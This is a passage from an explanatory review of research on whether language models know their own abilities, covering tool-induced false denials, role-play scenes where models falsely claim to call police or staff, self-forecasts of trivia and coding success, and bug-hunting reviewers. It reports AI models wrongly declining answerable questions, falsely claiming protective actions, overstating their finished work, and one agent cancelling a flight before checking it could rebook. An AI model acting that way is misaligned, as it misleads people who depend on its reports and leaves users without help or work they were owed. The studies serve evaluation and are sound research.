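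The models had the knowledge to answer, and the questions were neither offensive nor ambiguous, so the tool is the remaining explanation. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's function as a limit on what they may answer. Accuracy fell most when the tool's function was closest to the question. When the tool could evaluate definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one, the median model answered only 37% correctly, compared with 91% for questions about units of measurement.

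Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%. Such a large gain from one sentence suggests that the model already had the ability. However, the sentence also made some models less likely to use the tool when they needed it.

None of the six models is among the newest, and two were barely affected. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, and their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the models they tested. They counted correct answers rather than denials, so their figures don't measure how often models falsely say "I can't".

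### How a denial can cause the failure it predicts

A model that says it can't do something usually doesn't try, and so it fails. Its claim therefore affects the test result. Flash-Lite answered 497 of the 500 questions correctly without a tool, but lost 380 of those answers when the tool was available. Someone who saw only the conversations with the tool would repeatedly find a denial followed by no answer, and might conclude that the model knew its limits. Only comparison with the conversations without the tool shows that it knew the answers.

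Repeating a test doesn't correct for refusals. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of the tasks it attempts, but a certain prompt leads it to decline four times out of five. Its success rate with that prompt is 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%, and more runs with the same prompt would only make that estimate more precise. A tester who recorded refusals separately from failed attempts would see that the model nearly always succeeds when it tries. But the 95% could overstate the model's ability if it tends to decline tasks it would have failed.

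It is safer to ask a model whether it can do a task in one conversation and set the task in another, with an instruction to attempt it regardless. A language model bases each reply on everything earlier in the conversation, including any statement that it can't do the task. Earlier exchanges can change the result in either direction. Paturi and colleagues repeated their questions after the model had used the tool once for its proper purpose. Of the 1,056 answers that the six models had lost when the tool became available, 410 came back, but 232 answers that had survived were lost.

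None of this requires a model to underperform on purpose, which is a separate problem in formal tests.

### Claiming to have called the police

When a model falsely claims it can act, the claim can take the place of the action. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Eunna Lee (2026) collected cases in which models claimed to protect people by means they didn't have. One model, playing an assistant on a plane, said it would "gently fan" a passenger's arm with its hand. A false claim of protection is more dangerous than a false denial of ability, because someone who believes help is coming may not call for it.

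Lee gave eight models the role of an assistant at places such as a water park, a bar and a library. The prompts didn't say what the assistant could do, and the models had no tools. Someone then described an incident, often an injury, and asked for help. In another version of each scene, several people argued about the incident as it happened. Each model went through 17 scenes 100 times, for 13,600 sessions in total. A response counted as a false claim if the model presented itself as able to do something it couldn't, such as call the police.

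The first two columns below average Lee's results over six scenes in service settings. The last averages two scenes of violence between partners.

| Model | One person reports | Several people speak | Partner violence, several people speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 0% |
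| Qwen3-235B | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

The severity of the conflict doesn't explain the pattern. Claude made false claims in 92% of sessions in which both parties to a quarrel over a library book spoke, though nobody was hurt, but in only 10% of sessions in which one partner attacked the other with a blade. The error also occurs with a single speaker, the usual format for an assistant. When one person reported a fight over a poolside spot, Claude made false claims in 57% of sessions, and Gemini, GPT and Grok did so in 95% to 100%.

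According to Lee, models infer their abilities from their role. A real water-park assistant could summon staff, so a model in that role writes as if it could too. Reports of partner violence are different because safety training teaches models to refer the person to a crisis service. When one person reported partner violence, all eight models made such referrals in 76% to 100% of sessions and never claimed an ability they lacked.

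Lee presents this as an interpretation, and the experiment didn't test it directly. It lacked an obvious control, a sentence in the prompt saying that the assistant can only send text. If adding that sentence largely eliminated the false claims, the inference from role to ability would be a good explanation. If the claims continued, the models might be playing a part, as Lee suspects Grok was in the scene on the plane. Grok never claimed to treat a passenger's burn when the passenger wrote to it alone, but always did when a crew member joined the conversation.

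The exact rates also depend on Lee's choices. Each scene had only one wording, and the version with several speakers included an extra instruction about the reply's format. An offer such as "do you want me to call the staff?" counted as a false claim, although an assistant in a real water park might well have a way to alert them. In those cases the model's mistake was assuming it had a tool that nobody had mentioned.

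This is nearly the reverse of what happened with the unneeded tools. Flash-Lite apparently treated a weather tool as a limit on what it could do, while the models in Lee's scenes may have treated a job title as if it gave them new powers. If both interpretations are right, telling a model clearly what it can and can't do should reduce both errors.

### Bold models and modest ones

Models also differ in how confidently they describe their abilities in general. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's confidence in their own competence. It has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort", each rated from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models filled it in without doing a task first, and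 also after three math problems, three common-sense questions or three summaries.

The models' self-ratings were stable, with 95% of the scores on individual statements identical in all three repetitions, but they didn't match how well the models performed. All ten models answered every math and common-sense question correctly, yet their total self-ratings after the math problems ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4. The models' performance differed only on the summaries. Grok 4 and GPT-4o did worst, each missing key details in two of the three summaries, but Grok 4 rated itself 31 and GPT-4o rated itself 21.

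Jackson and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect a "communication posture" more than competence. Models with low scores tended to say that words such as "effort" don't apply to software, while those with high scores answered as a confident person might. Qwen3-30B scored the minimum of 10 when it hadn't done a task and 30 after the math problems. More general questions leave more room for this kind of variation.

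However, the study is a limited test of self-knowledge. It used only nine tasks, and six were too easy to distinguish the models. None of the questionnaire's items were about these tasks, either. A model could predict exactly how well it would summarize a medical note and still disagree with the statement that it can remain calm when facing difficulties.

### Asking whether before asking how

Whether a model admits that a specific task is impossible can depend on how it is asked. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded beams and spinning disks. Some designs were impossible because the load or speed was beyond the point of failure. Three models marked beams as "solved" at loads 10% to 30% above the collapse limit, although they calculated that limit precisely in separate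 questions. In many of these replies, the models even noted that the design exceeded the limit.

When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly judged every design in a new set, including impossible ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer. So at least for these two models, the false "solved" answers didn't come from an inability to judge the design. Models may be more likely to give a full answer when asked for one. It would make sense to ask whether a task is possible before asking for the result, though these experiments cover only one narrow kind of engineering problem.

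Trying to fix one error can make the other worse, since a model that learns to admit its limits may start to deny abilities it has. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for both at once, using 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask for clarification on a nearly identical one, for instance because a necessary tool is missing. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

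Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs correct, and 13 models scored below 50%. How well a model did the tasks was largely unrelated to how well it chose when to decline. These scores cover more than claims about ability, because on some tasks the model should have held back for other reasons, such as conflicting instructions or high stakes.

For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues check the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message, because the two can differ. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled the flight before looking for a seat. They then correctly reported that they couldn't rebook, but the traveler was already without a flight.

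## Can models tell in advance which questions they can answer?

A model's answer to a vague question about its abilities depends partly on how it interprets words such as "draw" and "search". Trivia questions leave much less room for interpretation, because the model's answer can be checked against the correct one. If models have any information about their own limits, it should show in their forecasts of whether they will answer individual questions correctly.

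### Knowing an answer and checking one

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct when it is shown that answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, given only the question, so it is the only one of the two that is a forecast.

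The work came from Anthropic and used models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of which were trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. To measure P(True), the researchers had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, asked whether this was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to "(A)". The model judged short answers more accurately when it first saw several of its own attempts at the same question. For example, if it is asked who the third US president was and sees "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once, the repetition suggests that Jefferson is correct.

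Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to produce P(IK). For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict the label from the question alone. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30, the best prediction is a 0.67 probability of "I know". They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains. Researchers therefore read P(IK) from the added output, and the model doesn't tell it to users.

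The largest model learned to do this well for trivia. Kadavath and colleagues then tried it on other kinds of question, with and without training on those kinds:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
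| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest example of what carried over from trivia. A model trained only on trivia could largely separate the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its probabilities were far off, with a Brier score more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it almost always gave low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

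The direction of the error also depended on the training. Forecasts for the school math problems were mostly too low after training on trivia and too high after training on all four kinds. So someone who uses such a forecaster on a new kind of question can't assume that its errors will be cautious.

P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer. The figure rose to 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had never trained on questions with articles attached.

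A high P(IK) doesn't always mean knowledge, however. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a neat example, which is to ask for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that names one at random would deserve a P(IK) of about 0.75. (Whether P(IK) reflects what this particular model knows or just how hard the question is for anyone is a separate problem.)

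### Forecasting a score

Chatbot users can't read an extra output, so they have to ask the chatbot how well it will do. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked both people and chatbots to forecast their own scores in three games. The first was to identify 20 quick sketches. The second had 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The third had 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. Each question in the last two games had two options, so guessing would get about half of them right.

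In each game, the players first answered a few practice questions and then learned the correct answers. They then forecast their score, played without feedback, and estimated how they had done. Between 110 and 164 people played each game. Each chatbot played the sketch game 30 times and each of the other two games 100 times.

| Game | Player | Average forecast | Average score | Average estimate afterwards |
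|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
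| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Most of the chatbots' forecasts were too high, except Claude Sonnet's. The most striking was Gemini's forecast that it would recognize half of the sketches left after five practice ones. It recognized fewer than 5%, so it had probably failed nearly all the practice sketches and then received the right answers before making that forecast.

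Averaging makes people's forecasts look more accurate than they are, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. In the trivia game, people's average forecast was within half a question of their average score, but individual forecasts missed by 3.5 questions on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's missed by only 2.2, though nearly all in the same direction. By this measure, both Claude models forecast more accurately than people in both games they played, while ChatGPT and Gemini did better than people in some games and worse in others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a hundred runs of one chatbot are much more alike than a hundred people.

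People and chatbots differed most in how they revised their estimates after the game. People lowered theirs every time, which brought them closer to their true scores in two games, but in the trivia game their new estimates were below the score they would get by guessing. ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs every time, although their forecasts were already too high. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack this. It's also possible that the chatbots added up the confidence they had stated for each answer, which would make the total too high if each figure was inflated.

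Haiku lowered its estimate in both of its games, and each time the new estimate was closer to its score. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, therefore goes too far in reporting that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

Cash and colleagues also had people and chatbots predict American football results and Oscar winners, but asked them to estimate how many of their picks would be right only after they had made them. These estimates are therefore judgments of finished work, and they were fairly accurate. Over 15 runs, Gemini's average estimate and average score were both 6.13 out of nine Oscars, while people estimated 4.29 and got 3.65. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67% of football games right and got 66%, while Google's Bard estimated 66% and got 57%.

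### Picking out the hard questions

A forecast total can't show which questions a model will get right. To find that out, one has to ask about each question. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models. Each model gave its chance of success before answering and again afterwards, on questions about facts, logic and mathematics. These are the average AUROC values before answering:

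| Models | Facts | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Five open models | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.61 is only slightly better than guessing. Kale found that confidence was more accurate after answering than before in nearly all settings, with the largest improvement in mathematics. This makes sense, because a written solution gives the model more new material to check than a one-line fact does.

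In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) used rankings instead of percentages. They gave 15 models groups of four questions, along with the answers, and had each model sort the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. In a separate session, the model answered each question. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, even though the reasoning models got more of the questions right.

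These figures partly measure how well models predicted the length of their responses. Ezra and colleagues ranked a question as harder if the model got it wrong, but when two questions had the same outcome, they ranked the one with the longer response as harder. The reasoning models answered 88% of questions correctly, so both answers would be right in about 78% of random pairs (0.88 × 0.88), and length alone determined the order of those pairs. For the strongest models, the test therefore mostly measured whether they could predict how much they would write, rather than whether they would be correct.

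The benchmark has two other parts. In one, each model was given about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful, and predicted whether it would answer each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they wouldn't answer requests that they then answered, which resembles the false denials that Anthropic found. But each model also judged whether its own response counted as an answer, so some of the errors may come from that judgment rather than the prediction. In the other part, models predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time.

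### Asking about effort, and watching choices

Part of the problem may be asking models about "confidence". In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 for confidence and for six other qualities taken from psychology: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. High effort ratings predicted failure, and for most models effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, each model's most predictive rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than its confidence rating.

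Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results makes the gain look larger than it would be in practice. But effort was the best rating so often that luck is an unlikely explanation. It was most useful on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence were more useful when the model only had to recall something. That pattern is plausible because harder calculations take more steps, while trying to recall a date takes no more steps when the model has forgotten it.

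Models gave all of these ratings after answering, so the ratings measure how well models judge finished work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran a smaller test of advance judgment by letting six models decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 32.2% right when it was only given the option to decline, 35.2% when it first considered its confidence, and 39.4% when it considered the effort required.

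A model can raise that figure by declining almost everything, so the researchers also scored the decisions to decline. Their score combines two measures, the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong and the share of its likely failures that it declined. Claude's score was 0.32 when it was free to decline, 0.49 with confidence and 0.59 with effort. Gemini 3 Flash never scored above 0.07. Its advance ratings were informative, but it didn't use them to choose which questions to decline.

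This gap between ratings and decisions is a reason to study decisions directly. Ackerman (2025) adapted a method from animal research in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Animals can't report their confidence, but they can skip a test they expect to fail. In Ackerman's "delegate game", a model sees a record of how well an imaginary teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. A model that knows its limits should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

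Ackerman had already tested 17 models on the same questions, which covered science and general facts. He then measured how closely each model's decisions followed its earlier results, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's subject and length. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, many models scored above zero and newer ones tended to do better, but the highest score was 0.3. A model can be unsure and still answer correctly, so Ackerman also compared the decisions with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers. That relationship reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

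How hard a question looked often affected the decision to delegate as much as anything specific to the model did, and some signs of difficulty were misleading. Several models delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. Some delegated almost nothing, even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models leaned toward answering in all but one of the tests. Training can make a model reluctant to delegate, just as it can make one sound confident, so these choices are not a pure measure of self-knowledge. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than either the model or the teammate would have alone.

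### When the model solves the question first

A reasoning model may solve the question in its hidden reasoning before it states a probability, in which case it is judging an answer it has already worked out rather than forecasting whether it can find one.

*CALIBER* (2026) expresses the difference in symbols. If x is the question, z the reasoning and ŷ the answer, a forecast estimates

P(correct | x)

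while confidence stated at the end estimates

P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

Suppose a model solves each of 100 equations on half of its attempts. The right forecast for every equation is 50%, which gives perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. After one attempt at each, a model that could detect all its own errors would assign 100% to the equations it had solved and 0% to the others, for an AUROC of 1. If it made those attempts in its hidden reasoning, a tester would wrongly conclude that it could predict which equations it would solve before trying them.

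Attempting a question first doesn't always improve a model's forecast of whether it will answer correctly, though. In models that handle both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that the probability of the final answer rose during the reasoning at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The model had settled on an answer before writing it, so a "forecast" made at that point could be more confident without being any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

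One remedy is to turn the reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did. How much that distorts the forecast depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that predicts world events. Without reasoning, the model gave its usual answer to 67% of questions, and its confidence was about the same. The distortion is probably greater in mathematics, where answers depend mostly on reasoning.

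Reasoning can also change how a model judges itself. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning withdrew 8.6%. The models differ in other ways too, but with a gap this large, it is risky to assume that results with reasoning off also hold with it on.

Another remedy is to prevent the model from writing out a solution before it chooses. In one version of the delegate game, the model could output only its choice to answer or delegate, and models could still succeed. This rules out a long calculation, but perhaps not a short one. A model asked whether it can name the capital of Australia may retrieve "Canberra" internally before it outputs a word, so forecasting and answering may not be clearly distinct for simple facts.

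Testers can also ask for the forecast before the model sees the questions, as Cash and colleagues did. The model then can't solve the questions first, but it can forecast only how many it will get right. Asking for confidence after the reasoning but before the answer doesn't rule out that the model has already solved the question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) used that order and acknowledges that the model may have produced the confidence figure along with its reasoning.

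If testers can read the model's reasoning, they could let it think before forecasting, discard every forecast whose reasoning already contains an answer, and report how many remain. This would test the model as it normally runs. However, the remaining questions would tend to be harder than the full set, because the model would more often have solved the easy ones while thinking.

### How much foresight the results support

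The results indicate that, before answering, models have some information about which questions they will get right, and that what they say or do reflects part of it. None of the studies found a model whose stated forecasts were reliable across different kinds of question. People could reasonably use these forecasts to decide which answers to check first, but a stated 80% chance of being right means little until someone has compared that model's forecasts with its results on similar questions.

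It's less clear whether models are improving. Ackerman found that newer models did better in the delegate game, but the newest he tested date from August 2025. Cash and colleagues saw no clear progress in the chatbots they tested between late 2023 and early 2025. The most recent models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average AUROC on factual questions was no higher than that of the much smaller open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which will answer more questions correctly, but that alone won't make them better at predicting which ones they will get wrong.

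## Can models tell in advance whether they will finish a programming job?

Unlike a one-answer trivia question, a programming job can take dozens of steps, and a model predicting whether it will finish has to allow for all of them. Testers can easily verify the result directly by running the finished code against hidden tests, which are small programs that check the code's behavior and that the model doesn't see.

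### Short problems

In the first of their three experiments, Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts from Llama, GPT and Claude models on the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench. Every model forecast a higher success rate than it achieved, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. The prompt warned that failure would be costly, which should have made the forecasts more cautious if it had any effect, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence.

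Barkan and colleagues tested whether stronger models forecast better by ordering the models in each family by their average score on four capability benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up the order and AUROC tended to rise, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Claude trend could be luck, since it appeared in only one family out of three and each family had only a handful of models. It could also come from something in Anthropic's training, which this experiment didn't examine.

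### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from its record.

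Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 problems that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They adjusted the problems for two models that came out later. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so exactly half the offers at each position were solvable. This design makes the results easy to interpret, but it leaves out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed. Predictions based only on how hard a problem is for models in general would therefore do as well here as predictions based on a model's own strengths.

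Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and kept earning roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Some models didn't adjust despite their own results and instructions to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

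The odd thing is that the models whose profits rose were hardly any better at ranking the contracts. To see how that can happen, let *h* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *f* the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the offers are solvable, its average profit per offer, in dollars, is

profit = (h − f) / 2

A model that accepts every contract has *h* = *f* = 1 and breaks even, while a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents. AUROC summarizes *h* and *f* over every possible cut-off, but profit depends only on the cut-off the model uses. A model can therefore earn more by accepting fewer contracts, even if its ranking of them stays the same.

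Suppose a model forecasts either a 95% or an 80% chance of success on each contract, and gives the higher figure to 60% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones. Its AUROC is about 0.63. If it accepts every contract with a forecast of at least 75%, it accepts them all and breaks even. Now suppose a few failures lead it to lower every forecast by ten points, to 85% and 70%. It then accepts only the higher group, which is just under half the offers, and earns (0.60 − 0.35)/2, or 12.5 cents per offer. Its AUROC is unchanged, and its average forecast has fallen only from 87% to 77%.

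The result in this example depends heavily on the 75% cut-off. A model that maximized its average profit would accept anything above 50%, and would have gone on accepting everything. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk averse, meaning they required better odds than that. At a cut-off of 75%, a lost dollar counts three times as much as a gained one. The prompt may explain part of this, because it included an instruction to decline any contract the models weren't confident about.

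Barkan and colleagues also conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. For each level of running profit, they found the forecast cut-off that best matched a model's decisions, and these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. This suggests that models took on bad contracts because their forecasts were too high, not because they ignored them. However, the test was sometimes easy to pass, since a model that accepts every contract fits a low cut-off perfectly. Each model also stated its forecast just before its decision in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to agree.

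A second check adds less than it seems to. If *p* is the cut-off at running profit *w*, and *u* is how much the model values each level of profit, then a rational model that is undecided about a contract satisfies

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Barkan and colleagues solved the equation for *u* and found that *u* rose with profit for every model, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation guarantees that result for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so no model could have failed this test.

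### Forecasts during a long job

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a problem report, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of them, with a limit of 70 tool calls (such as commands) per task, and asked for a forecast after every call. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. The first forecast came after one tool call, so it wasn't strictly in advance, but one call seldom reveals much.

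They expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest model at the tasks. The Sonnet models quickly raised their forecasts on tasks they would solve, which improved their AUROC at first. But they also slowly raised their forecasts on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking the tasks as they worked.

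One plausible reason for the rising confidence is that an agent sees signs of progress even when the job is failing. It finds the right file, makes an edit and sees its own test pass, whether or not the hidden tests will. Reflecting on submitted work helped somewhat, as several Sonnet models ranked the tasks much better when they did so.

Barkan and colleagues had switched off hidden reasoning for the short problems, but they could leave it on for the long tasks. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and ranking.

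### A second agent as forecaster

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks and newer models. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and gave them to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. As in the login service example, a second agent running the same model gave the estimates, so the results concern what a model can predict about another copy's work.

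| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

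Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with a task's difficulty. GPT's and Claude's forecasts contained some information, but they were less accurate than predicting the model's actual success rate for every task. The forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. Predicting the actual success rate every time would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively.

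For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the agent making the later estimates could see the finished patch. The intervals overlap heavily. For Claude's AUROC, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If there were no real difference, the earlier forecasts would still rank the tasks better for all three models one time in eight by chance, and perhaps more often, because the models faced the same 100 tasks. The results therefore don't establish that seeing the patch makes the estimates worse, though it is surprising that it didn't clearly improve them.

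Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an outside setting. The reviewer estimated 82% after seeing the patch, but the patch failed.

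Suvarna and colleagues give an even more extreme example from the terminal task that Qwen3.5-9B solved once in 32 attempts. Before starting, the model gave itself an 18% chance of solving it. When it later reviewed its attempts, it judged 31 successful. They picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) suggests that estimates also run high because models can't allow for problems they don't foresee. The agents in the study completed 60.7% of their assigned tasks on average and could often fix a defect once someone had pointed it out. They were much less reliable at noticing, as they worked, that their own change would cause a failure later.

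Kaddour and colleagues also had an agent estimate the chances of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence mostly fell, the opposite of the Sonnet results. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. But the drop was little help in identifying which jobs would fail, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the jobs that succeeded than on those that failed. The difference from the Sonnet results may be due to the prompt, since this agent was a separate observer told to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is unclear.

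Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Before starting work, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Does looking for bugs help?

In the main experiment, reviewers judged whether a patch was correct. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told them to find what was wrong with the patch before judging it. One patch that failed had added a single line to make a library catalog show a new kind of identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for problems traced the code further, found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and lowered the estimate to 25%.

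On average, this prompt lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points and brought them closer to the actual success rates. The model might notice real faults when it looks for bugs, which would lower its estimates more for bad patches than for good ones. Or the prompt might lower its estimates for all patches alike, which improves the average whenever estimates are too high.

For GPT, it was the second. The estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on those that failed, and the AUROC didn't improve. Someone could get the same benefit without the extra review by applying a correction to the ordinary estimates. Kaddour and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into more realistic ones, and the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. (Such a low error is less impressive than it looks, since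 saying 35% for every task would bring it to zero.)

The other two models lowered their estimates more on bad patches than on good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). Finding real faults would produce this pattern, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-hunting review also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task instead of 23.

A model might also favor its own work. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% against 72%. Since GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better. The estimates were too high for both models' patches.

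### What if the tests are wrong?

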